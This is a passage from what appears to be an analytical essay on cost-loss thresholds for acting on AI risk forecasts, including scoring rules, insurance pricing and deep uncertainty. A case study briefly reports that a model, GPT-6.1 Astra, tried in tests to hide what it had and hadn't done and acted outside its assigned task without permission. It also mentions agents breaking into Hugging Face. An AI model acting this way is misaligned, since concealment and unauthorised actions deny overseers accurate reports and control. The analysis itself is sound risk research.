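| Staffing incident response | Salaries | Contractors' fees, or harm from unhandled cases |
| Insuring against AI damage | The premium | The damage, up to the policy's limit |
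| Patching software | Staff time and downtime | Known roughly from past breaches |
| Monitoring a model | Known as a share of computing, not in dollars | Unknown |
| Delaying a release | The developer can estimate it | Unknown |
| Halting training | Idle chips, plus a lost lead over rivals | Unknown |

An agency knows what it pays its investigators. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of an information security analyst at about $125,000 in May 2024. Benefits typically add about 40% to wages, so an idle place costs around $15,000 a month. Suppose the agency can hire a contractor for $75,000 per case when it runs short. Each missing place then costs $60,000 more than employing an investigator, which is four times the cost of an idle place, as in the deepfake example. The contractor's fee is invented, but a real agency could ask for quotes.

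An insurance contract states both numbers. If $10 million of cover costs $400,000, θ is 0.04. A risk-neutral company should buy the cover if it thinks the chance of a full claim is above 4%, and a risk-neutral insurer should sell it if it thinks the chance is below 4%. This θ applies only to the purchase, because the company still bears any damage above $10 million.

For patching, IBM's yearly survey put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million in 2025. If an emergency patch costs $50,000 in staff time and downtime, θ is about 0.01. But some breaches cost far more than the average. In 2017 attackers entered the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw for which a fix had been available for two months, and the company later put its costs at about $1.4 billion, roughly 300 times IBM's average. Updates can also cause large losses, as in July 2024, when a faulty one from the security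 company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. Setting C at $50,000 leaves out the risk of a faulty update.

Figures for safeguards on the most advanced models are scarcer. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest research adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that the percentage varies considerably between tasks. Outsiders can't convert the percentage into dollars without knowing how much computing the system covers. Monitoring would cost $10 million a month if that computing costs $50 million a month, and $100 million if it costs $500 million.

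The cost of delaying a release depends on the sales lost because of the delay. OpenAI's investors put its revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to the Yicai article. If a one-month delay left OpenAI a month behind on that growth, it would lose about $330 million in revenue each quarter until it caught up. This estimate could be too high, because older models also bring in new customers and serving customers costs money. (OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter was $12.3 billion.) It could also be too low if customers move to a rival and stay there.

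Halting training leaves expensive chips without their planned work. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

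If a halt idles 100,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour, two weeks cost about $100 million. The cost would be lower if the developer used the chips for other work, as OpenAI did when it ran smaller training jobs and safety evaluations during its halt. The lost lead over rivals is harder to estimate because it depends on what the rivals do. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's later proposal that developers pass common safety checks before building more capable systems. If every developer had to stop at the same point, stopping would set each one back less relative to its rivals, so C and θ would both fall.

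### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests the model had tried to hide what it had and hadn't done, and had taken actions outside its assigned task without asking permission, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. An outsider trying to fill in the loss table for this decision would find the following:

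| Entry | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of holding the model back | Planned month of release, OpenAI's total revenue | Sales expected from this model, customers lost to rivals |
| Cost of more safeguards instead | About 20% of the computing monitored | The amount of computing, staff time |
| Chance of harm after release | The kinds of misbehaviour seen in tests | How often it happened and how often it would have caused harm |
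| Size of the harm | No estimate | Any estimate OpenAI made |
| Harm avoided by not releasing | Outside customers did not get the model | Risks from any use inside the company |

The money OpenAI had already spent on training the model is a sunk cost and belongs in none of these rows.

News reports also differ on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation but adds that OpenAI could still release the model later. A short delay costs weeks of extra sales, while a cancellation costs everything the model would have earned. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, which suggests that the gap in its product line was closer to weeks than to a year.

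If OpenAI weighed costs and acted only for safety, it must have expected the release to do at least as much harm as holding the model back would cost. An evaluator could infer from this a lower limit on the expected harm, but only in terms of the cost of holding the model back, which is also unknown. The Yicai article also reports that, after the August pause, sceptics wondered whether safety might become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs, which outsiders would find hard to check.

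A good forecast of hacking ability would not have helped much with this decision, because GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped over its behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already become the first model the company judged to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released that model with stronger safeguards.

### When crossing a threshold may cause no harm

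The cost-loss rule has so far treated L as the loss that a precaution would prevent if an AI system crossed the threshold. For most capability thresholds, this combines three separate unknowns. A crossing leads to harm only with some probability h, the harm has size L, and the safeguard prevents only a share e of it. If p is the forecast probability of a crossing, acting saves p·e·h·L on average and costs C. The user should therefore act when p exceeds

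θ = C / (e·h·L)

The biosecurity survey described earlier gives rough values for e and h. The median expert estimated that new language-model abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so h is 0.012. The median expert also estimated that controls on AI models and screening of orders for genetic material would remove 1.1 of those points, so e is about 0.92. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so L is about $1.3 trillion. If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, θ is about 0.07.

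Most decisions lack even a survey of this kind. The next table keeps C at $1 billion and e at 0.5, and varies the other two:

| L | θ if h = 1 | θ if h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2 | 20 (never act) |
| $100 billion | 0.02 | 2 (never act) |
| $1 trillion | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| $10 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

When θ is above 1, even a crossing that was certain to happen would not justify the cost, so no forecast leads to action. At θ = 0.0002, almost every forecast leads to action. In the persuasion tournament, the lowest probability that either group gave to an AI milestone that was later reached was 2.3%, more than a hundred times that θ. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% on yes/no questions, so no forecast on its platform could lead this user to do nothing. When every forecast leads to the same decision, all forecasters get the same score, however accurate they are.

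Even if some forecasters went below 0.02%, an evaluator could hardly tell whether those forecasts were justified. If crossings happened in 0.04% of the disputed questions, twice the user's θ, a reliable comparison would need about 78,000 of them. Someone facing this decision would learn more from research into h and L, because a better forecast of p would not change what she does.

The share e is also uncertain, especially when a developer relies on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards ranging from isolated test environments during research to protections against misuse after release. If two safeguards each stop 70% of harm and fail independently, together they stop 91%. If they fail in the same cases, the second adds nothing and e stays at 0.7.

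Evaluators must also choose whether to score forecasts by expected or actual harm. With L = $1 trillion and h = 0.01, θ is 0.2. In 99 of 100 crossings, no harm occurs, and a forecaster whose warning led to a $1 billion safeguard looks wasteful. In the other crossing, the safeguard prevents $500 billion of damage. Scoring each miss by its expected harm removes this luck from the ranking, but any error in h then becomes an error in the score.

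### Where the loss table breaks down

#### Losses without a finite average

The Pareto distribution that Cebrian and colleagues used for AI damage has a finite mean because its shape parameter, a, is 1.5. At a shape of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Above 1 it is

mean = smallest loss × a/(a − 1)

If the smallest loss is $10 million, the mean loss is $110 million with a shape parameter of 1.1 and $1.01 billion with a shape parameter of 1.01. L, and therefore θ, differs about ninefold between the two, and a handful of past disasters could not show which shape parameter is right.

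Real losses have a ceiling, because nobody can lose more than exists. But when the tail is heavy enough, the mean depends largely on the ceiling. At a shape of 0.5, the mean is about $620 million if we count every loss above $10 billion as $10 billion, and about $20 billion if we put the ceiling at $10 trillion. The evaluator can't determine from past losses which ceiling to use.

#### Different people pay

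Suppose a delay would cost a developer $300 million, and a crossing without the delay would cause $2 billion of expected harm, all of which the delay would prevent. If the developer would lose only $200 million of that through lawsuits and lost business, its own θ is 300/200 = 1.5, so delaying is never in its interest. Counting everyone's losses, θ is 300/2,000 = 0.15. A forecast of 30% would therefore justify the delay for the public but not for the developer.

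The public's C differs as well. When a developer's customers go to a rival, the rival gains part of what the developer loses, and the public loses only the use of a better model for a while. Governments bear little of either cost directly. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A score based on the government's costs could rank forecasters differently from one based on OpenAI's, so the evaluator has to state whose losses the table contains.

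#### Harm that never happened

Nobody can observe the damage that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done to outside users in October, because OpenAI didn't release it. Effective precautions prevent the harms that would have provided evidence for estimating h and L, and the remaining data can mislead. Suppose a developer has 100 models, half with a 10% chance of causing harm and half with a 1% chance, and fully protects the first half. Estimating h from the unprotected models would give 1%, a tenth of the true value for the protected models.

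Red-team exercises and near misses provide some evidence, although a contained test may not show how much damage the same behaviour would do outside the test. A staggered release could help by allowing a comparison between customers with and without access. But if a government first approves the customers it trusts most, the early results will understate the risk. Choosing early customers at random from those considered safe enough would give a fairer comparison.

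#### Steps that cannot be undone

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them. A cost table with only two actions, release and withhold, leaves out the option of waiting to learn more before deciding.

Suppose releasing a model earns $150 million and does $1 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. If the developer's only options are to release the model or never release it, it should release when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is below 15%. If the developer can also run a month-long test that costs $20 million and reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, it should release immediately only when p is below about 2.4%, give up on the model only when p is above about 87%, and test otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 20%, which led to opposite decisions without the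 test, now both lead to testing.

A less reliable test would narrow the middle range, but even partial information can be very valuable when there is a threshold. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) cites an estimate that knowing early where climate thresholds lie could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product.

#### One forecast, many users

The developer, its insurers, regulators and thousands of companies with software to patch may all rely on the same forecast of hacking ability. The evaluator could add up their regrets in dollars if their losses were separate, but usually one user's action changes another's losses. For example, a bank with a threshold of θ = 0.02 should patch urgently when the forecast is 3%. If the developer's safeguards stop half of all attacks, they halve the bank's expected loss and raise its θ to 0.04, so a 3% forecast no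 longer justifies the expense of urgent patching. Calculating the bank's and the developer's regrets as if the other had done nothing, then adding them, would count the same attacks twice.

#### Harms that people refuse to price

Many people object to putting a dollar value on deaths, and no agreed figure exists for losing control of a government or for human extinction. Some researchers argue that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people, because it would also destroy humanity's future. On that view, almost any L puts θ so close to zero that forecasts no longer affect the decision.

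A decision can imply a price for a life even if nobody states one. An agency that declines to spend $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths has declined to pay $1 million for each death it could expect to prevent. An evaluator can also count deaths and dollars separately. If one forecaster's advice would have led to fewer deaths and lower spending than another's, she ranks higher whatever the price of a life. The evaluator needs a price only when the advice that would have led to fewer deaths would also have led to higher spending.

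### Deciding under deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty means nobody can estimate the probabilities or stakes with reasonable confidence. Scholars disagree about what a decision maker should do in that case, and under some of their proposals, no forecast would change the decision.

#### Quantify anyway

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent concept in practical policymaking and that agencies should estimate costs and benefits even for catastrophes. The argument draws on the economist Milton Friedman's view that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event. Commuters may say that nobody can know the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, which they would not do if they thought an attack likely. A regulator facing a dangerous technology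 must also make a choice, even if it is to do nothing.

A second argument is that people can lose money if the probabilities implied by their bets are inconsistent. Someone willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI system crosses a threshold, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if none does, would pay $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. Critics reply that a sensible person can decline both bets.

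Other economists think the numbers themselves are misleading. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for assigning a probability to, for example, the price of copper in twenty years. John Kay and Mervyn King say the same of pandemics, nuclear annihilation and subjection to robots. Farber cites a well-known experiment showing that most people would rather bet on a colour drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain this preference. Farber thinks such caution can be reasonable outside a laboratory, because a contradiction between two models suggests that people do not understand the situation, and both models may be wrong.

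Friedman's argument may be enough for scoring, although it proves less than it seems to. A commuter who takes the train reveals only that her probability is below the level at which she would stay at home. A decision-based score requires no more information about p than this, so a forecaster who can't choose between 1% and 5% can still give clear advice to a user with θ = 0.2. But if h and L are just as vague, the difficulty returns, because nobody knows where θ is. Phillips-Robins accepts that analysts should not rely on numbers alone when a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and asks agencies to justify such decisions in words as well.

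#### Precaution and the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has defended versions of it for catastrophes. As Farber describes them, under the mildest version regulators need only take very unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stronger one, they add a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, whose size depends on its cost. Under the most demanding, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome, for some catastrophic risks and with limits to keep its use sensible.

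A developer following maximin would buy a $1 billion safeguard that halves a possible $1 trillion loss whether the forecast probability of that loss is 40% or 0.01%. Because the probability doesn't affect the decision, a decision-based score can't rank the forecasts. Farber calls the rule a blunt tool when precaution is expensive. Phillips-Robins objects that precaution is theoretically unjustified for extreme risks and often doesn't determine what to do. For example, withholding a model that finds software flaws may prevent attacks, but it may also leave those flaws for an attacker to find first.

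Farber favours a compromise called α-maxmin, which averages the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. (This α is unrelated to the staffing quantile.) Suppose C is $1 billion, e is 0.5, L is $1 trillion, and h is known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.1. Then θ is 0.18 with α = 0.1, 0.04 with α = 0.5, and 0.02 with α = 0.9. Forecasts matter again, and officials have to choose only α, which expresses how pessimistic they want to be. Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand that choice. The result still depends on someone deciding which worst case is plausible enough to include. Raising the upper limit of h from 0.1 to 1 would reduce every θ here to about a tenth of its value.

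#### Robust choices

An analyst can look for an action that does tolerably well under many sets of assumptions rather than the best action under one. In Robust Decision Making, a method developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, analysts test policies against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which each policy fails, then redesign the policies and test them again.

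For example, a developer might choose between doing nothing, paying $0.2 billion for monitoring that prevents 40% of the harm, and paying $1 billion for a long delay that prevents 90%. The forecast probability of a crossing is 10%, and nobody knows whether the expected harm from one is $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. The table shows how much worse each action is, in $ billion, than the best action for each level of harm.

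| Action | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Monitoring | 0.16 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Long delay | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a forecast of 10%, the delay is never more than $0.91 billion worse than the best action, so it is the most robust of the three actions. With a forecast of 1%, the delay could be $0.99 billion worse, while neither of the others could be more than $0.2 billion worse. A developer who chooses this way still needs to know whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth, and an evaluator can score forecasters by the actions their forecasts would have led to. The choice also depends heavily on the three levels of harm. Without the $100 billion level, doing nothing would be reasonable even at 10%.

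#### Tolerable risk

Regulators in other industries sometimes set a maximum acceptable probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. Farber describes a related rule that requires the odds of a specified disaster to stay below a set level.

If a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and h is 0.01, a developer has to act whenever p is above 1%. This limit implies a dollar value for the catastrophe, even if nobody states one. If acting costs $1 billion and halves the risk, someone weighing costs would choose the same 1% threshold only if they valued the catastrophe at $20 trillion. If acting costs $10 million, the implied value is $200 billion.

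AI developers have adopted rules that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a model that reaches a Critical threshold requires such safeguards during development too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do. These rules make forecasts of when models will reach the thresholds useful for planning, but they include no estimate of how much worse it is to be caught unprepared than to prepare too early.

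#### How insurers price scenarios

Insurers cover events that have almost no history by estimating the damage in a few scenarios and capping payouts. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. If L is that figure, h is 0.01 and e is 0.5, θ is about 0.06 for a $1 billion safeguard.

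Premiums are a poor guide to probabilities, however. Suppose an insurer sells a single $100 million policy against an event with a 1% yearly chance. Its expected payout is $1 million. But if it must hold enough capital to pay in full, and its investors want an 8% return on that capital, it has to charge about $8.3 million. Dividing the premium by the policy limit would then give a probability of 8.3%. Insurers need less capital per policy when they sell many policies with unrelated risks, but if the policies all cover the same widely used AI model, it could cause claims on all of them at once.

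The price also excludes damage above the limit. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and the US government agreed to share the losses, with a cap of $100 billion a year. An evaluator can use insurers' figures for ordinary AI damage, but for a catastrophe, most of L may be uninsured.

### What the law defines as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several dangers, such as an AI model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but amendments later brought its text close to California's.

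These definitions make it fairly clear what would count when question writers ask whether an incident of this size will occur. They are much less useful for setting L, because $1 billion is the minimum damage for a catastrophe and the average is higher. If damage above that minimum followed a Pareto distribution, the average would be $3 billion at a shape of 1.5 and $11 billion at 1.1. An evaluator who used the legal minimum as L for a $1 billion safeguard that halves the harm would get θ = 2 and conclude that the safeguard is never worth buying.

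Neither law gives values for C, e or h. The death and damage thresholds in each definition also differ in value. At $13 million per life, 50 deaths come to $650 million, well below the $1 billion damage threshold. Damage spread over many small incidents may fall outside the definitions, so a million separate frauds of $2,000 could cost $2 billion without any of them counting as a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With a $1 billion safeguard, e = 0.5 and h = 0.1, a loss of $200 billion gives θ = 0.1, while California's minimum gives θ = 20.

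## Incentives, and the case for a score that ignores costs

Even when people know the costs well enough to build a score, forecasters who expect to be ranked by it may change what they report. A decision-based score is proper, so a forecaster can't expect to gain from a false report, but often she loses nothing by it either.

### What one decision's loss rewards

Suppose an evaluator ranks forecasters by the regret of a user with θ = 0.2. A forecaster who believes that a model has a 21% chance of crossing a threshold can report 21% or 99%. Either number leads the user to act, so both earn the same score whatever happens. She could round all her forecasts to 0% or 100% without lowering her score.

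The rounding doesn't hurt this user, but it might hurt anyone else who reads the forecasts. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that a scoring rule determines what a report means by determining which beliefs make it the best report to give. Here, 99% means only "above 20%". A bank with θ = 0.5 that took the 99% literally would buy a precaution it should not have bought. An evaluator who later calculated Brier scores from the same reports would be grading forecasters on numbers they had no incentive to make accurate.

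The score also affects where forecasters put their effort. Suppose a forecaster gives one model an 18% chance of crossing and another 60%, and has a day to study one of them. Studying either model is equally likely to raise or lower her forecast for it by 12 percentage points. The table shows how much studying each model would improve her expected score.

| Model | Forecast after study | Gain at θ = 0.2 | Gain at θ = 0.5 | Gain on the Brier score |
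|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% or 30% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Second | 48% or 72% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

A forecaster ranked at θ = 0.2 will study the first model, as that user needs, but the bank would want her to study the second. The Brier score gives equal reward for studying either model.

An evaluator can restore the incentive to report exact probabilities by mixing in some of the Brier score:

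score = (1 − λ) × elementary score at θ + λ × Brier score

Any λ above zero makes the mixture strictly proper. With λ = 0.1, a forecaster who believes 21% but reports 99% raises her expected score by 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.21)², or about 0.06. Since the Brier score averages over users with every θ, the mixture gives a small weight to users with other values of θ. The same approach works for incident counts. Shahroudi and colleagues note that the threshold-weighted CRPS is strictly proper when its weight is positive everywhere, so an agency that cares about counts above 15 could give lower counts a small weight instead of none.

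Mixing in the Brier score makes the score fit the decision less closely. This hardly matters for Ana and Ben, because Ben, whose advice cost the developer half as much, stays ahead until λ reaches about 0.59. In a closer contest, even λ = 0.1 can change the winner, because a forecaster whose Brier score is better by more than 0.09 will outrank one whose advice cost 0.01L less per question, or $200,000 when L is $20 million. The mixture also does little to change where forecasters spend their effort. With λ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, a day spent on the first model still earns about 32 times as much as a day spent on the second.

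### Counting the same costs twice

A forecaster who knows that misses do a lot of harm may feel she should warn more readily. If the user of the forecast then allows for the same harm, the two of them have counted it twice.

The developer that can pay $1 million for safeguards against $20 million of damage has a threshold of θ = 0.05, and a miss is 19 times as bad for it as a false alarm. Lena believes a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. To allow for the cost of a miss, she multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99, and reports 16%. The developer compares 16% with its 5% threshold and buys the safeguards, spending $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000. If Lena adjusts every forecast this way, the developer will buy safeguards whenever her real belief is above about 0.28%, which would make sense only if a dangerous model did $362 million of damage.

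Staffing forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for next month's incidents is roughly normal, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and an unhandled incident costs the agency four times as much as an idle place. The agency minimizes its expected cost by funding the 80% quantile, 13.4 places. If she gives 13.4 as her central forecast and the agency adds the same margin again, it will fund 16.7 places and its expected cost will rise by 27%. Its expected cost would be higher still if it funded only 10 places, so in this example counting the asymmetry twice does less harm than ignoring it.

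A proper score already discourages Lena from shading her forecast. At θ = 0.05, her expected elementary score is 0.0095 if she reports 1% and 0.0495 if she reports 16%. She has a reason to shade only if she cares more about something outside the score, such as blame for a missed disaster. A user who suspects shading can check her past forecasts. If Lena has given 16% to a hundred models and only one or two were dangerous, the user should lower her forecasts before applying θ.

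### Whether biased forecasts reveal unequal costs

Forecasters who keep missing in the same direction may be making a mistake, or they may be avoiding the error that hurts them more. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) tried to distinguish these explanations using a long-running survey of professional US forecasters. They studied 108 people who had each forecast national output growth in at least 20 quarters. For 90 of them, the average forecast was too low.

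Their method, from *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), multiplies the squared error by α when a forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. A forecaster who deliberately leans low should still make full use of what she knows, so the same value of α should explain her errors after both strong and weak quarters. If different pieces of information imply different values, unequal costs can't fully explain her errors.

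With α fixed at one half, which makes forecasting too much growth and too little equally bad, the tests rejected rational forecasting for between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters, depending on the information used. When α could vary, most of the tests rejected it for about as many forecasters as chance alone would produce, such as seven in one test and five in another. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, forecasting too much growth is one and a half times as bad as forecasting too little, which is plausible for someone advising a bank or a manufacturer.

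A smaller survey that recorded where forecasters worked gives similar evidence. The tests rejected the hypothesis of rational forecasting with equally costly errors in both directions for six of 15 forecasters in banking, one of 12 in industry and none of six academics. The direction of an error presumably mattered less to the academics, but six are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Unequal costs could explain the bias, but the evidence doesn't show that they do. Elliott and colleagues warn that with so few forecasts per person, their tests would often fail to detect a forecaster who used information badly. Forecasters may also adjust their forecasts to impress clients. Grolmusz (2023), in a thesis chapter written with Lieli and Stinchcombe, examines a serious problem in identifying α by this method.

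Lieli and Stinchcombe, in *On the recoverability of forecasters' preferences*, find that different loss functions can lead to the same forecasts in every situation, although this is rare among continuous loss functions. Otherwise, whether the loss function can be recovered depends on how much the forecaster's uncertainty varies. For example, a staffing forecaster whose forecasts are on average 3.4 incidents too high could be aiming for the 80% quantile or could simply be wrong. If her standard deviation doubled from 4 to 8, a deliberate margin should double too, while a fixed mistake would stay at 3.4. Few AI forecasters have a record long enough for this test, so it is easier to ask them for a whole distribution and let the user choose the margin.

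### The argument for a neutral score

Double counting is one reason to keep costs out of forecasting altogether. The full argument has five premises:

1. Forecasters are experts on what will happen, which gives them no special authority over how much harm is acceptable.
2. The people accountable for a decision, such as a company's board or elected officials, should make that judgment.
3. One forecast serves many users with different costs, and nobody can list them all in advance.
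4. A user who has the right probabilities can work out her own best action.
5. A strictly proper score gives forecasters a reason to report exact probabilities.

It follows, on this view, that evaluators should use a strictly proper score chosen without regard to anyone's costs.

The third premise is hard to dispute. Shahroudi and colleagues give weather forecasting as a case where developers can't anticipate every use of a model. The first premise needs some care, because the size of the damage is partly a factual question. A biosecurity expert may know better than a minister how many people an engineered virus would kill. She can also forecast that number and leave the minister to decide how much to spend on preventing those deaths.

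#### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave value judgments to others. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. By the same reasoning, a developer that declares a model to be below a risk threshold has already weighed a miss against a false alarm, even if it never specified θ.

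Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to accept, because a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p.

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) defended the reply. The hypothesis that a vaccine contains no live polio virus is the same whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, but a given probability might justify giving it only to the monkeys. There is therefore no single cost of wrongly accepting the hypothesis, and a scientific law bears on far more choices. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities and neither accept nor reject hypotheses, though he did not think this fully satisfactory.

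Jeffrey's argument is stronger where forecasters can report exact probabilities. Someone who offers a bet at nine to one is expressing a degree of belief, and doesn't need a second belief that 10% is the correct figure. But some of a forecaster's choices still depend on the stakes, such as when to stop investigating. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that Rudner's conclusion still holds for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. If an official wants a rating of low, medium or high, for example, the adviser has to decide where "medium" begins. The Australian meteorologists who capped their storm forecasts just below 30% faced a similar choice.

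#### Patton's objection

A different objection is that, although forecasters should supply only probabilities, it matters which strictly proper score is used to judge them. Patton rejects Gneiting's alternative of only naming the quantity wanted, and advises telling forecasters the exact loss function that will be used to rank them. No forecast they can realistically produce is best for every user, so they have to decide where to be accurate.

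Suppose a forecaster can afford only one of two sources, Hana's, which identifies a few very dangerous models, or Ivan's, which identifies half of all models as safe. If she expects to be judged by the Brier score, she should buy Hana's. If she knows that the ranking will use θ = 0.05, she should buy Ivan's. An evaluator who keeps the costs secret, or has none in mind, may therefore get honest probabilities based on research that is poorly suited to the decision.

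General scores can also reward work that helps nobody. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that AI developers know which public data series the benchmark uses and can train their systems on them. It also cites the benchmark's own finding that language models often copy market forecasts from their prompts. GPT-4.5 matched the market's forecast exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the market's at 0.994. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.) A copied forecast can have a good Brier score, but it doesn't help a user who can look up the market price. A money-metric value with that price as the baseline would give a perfect copy a score of zero.

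Patton's advice is compatible with most of the five premises. An evaluator can ask for full probabilities, announce the score, and have the accountable people supply its costs. The advice conflicts with the third premise, because a loss that suits one user draws research away from the questions that matter to others.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring is harder when the outcome depends on what the forecast's user does. A developer choosing between two release plans wants a conditional forecast of how much harm to expect under each, but it will see the outcome of only the plan it chooses.

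Suppose a developer is choosing between two systems for monitoring a model. The new one has a 60% chance of catching the next attack, and the old one has a 2% chance. Omar, the only person who knows this, forecasts both. The developer will install whichever system he rates higher and pay him according to his Brier score for that system, where a lower score is better. If he is honest, the developer installs the new system and his expected score is 0.24. If he rates the new system at 1%, the developer keeps the old one and his expected score is 0.02. He therefore does better by lying, and nobody will find out because the new system never runs. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports a proof that when a decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike solves this problem for a single expert.

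#### Paying the expert in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments would make an expert like Omar recommend the best action and predict its result honestly. They prove that, apart from special cases, every such payment amounts to giving or selling him shares in the project. One version pays

m × y − m²/2

where m is the value he predicts for the recommended action and y is the value the decision maker actually gets, with both positive. This is a payment, so higher is better. Suppose one release plan has an expected value of 8 and another has 6. Recommending the first and reporting 8 earns 64 − 32 = 32 on average. Recommending the second and reporting 6 earns 18, while recommending the first but claiming 10 earns 80 − 50 = 30. In effect, the expert buys m shares at a rising price, and he does best to stop when the price reaches what he thinks a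 share is worth.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payment can give the expert a strict incentive to report the expected value of the recommended action, but not the probabilities behind it, which a developer might also want. For example, a 10% chance of losing $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $10 million, and the expert gains nothing by saying which one the developer faces. If only two outcomes are possible, the expected value is enough to determine their probabilities.

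The method also requires the developer to follow the recommendation and to be able to measure y. Nobody has a reliable figure for y when a release might cause a catastrophe. If the developer consults several experts, none of them must be allowed to profit if the project fails, so the developer can't let anyone bet against the project. The developer also can't pay experts in proportion to how much they change its mind, although prediction markets pay this way.

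#### Other ways to keep experts honest

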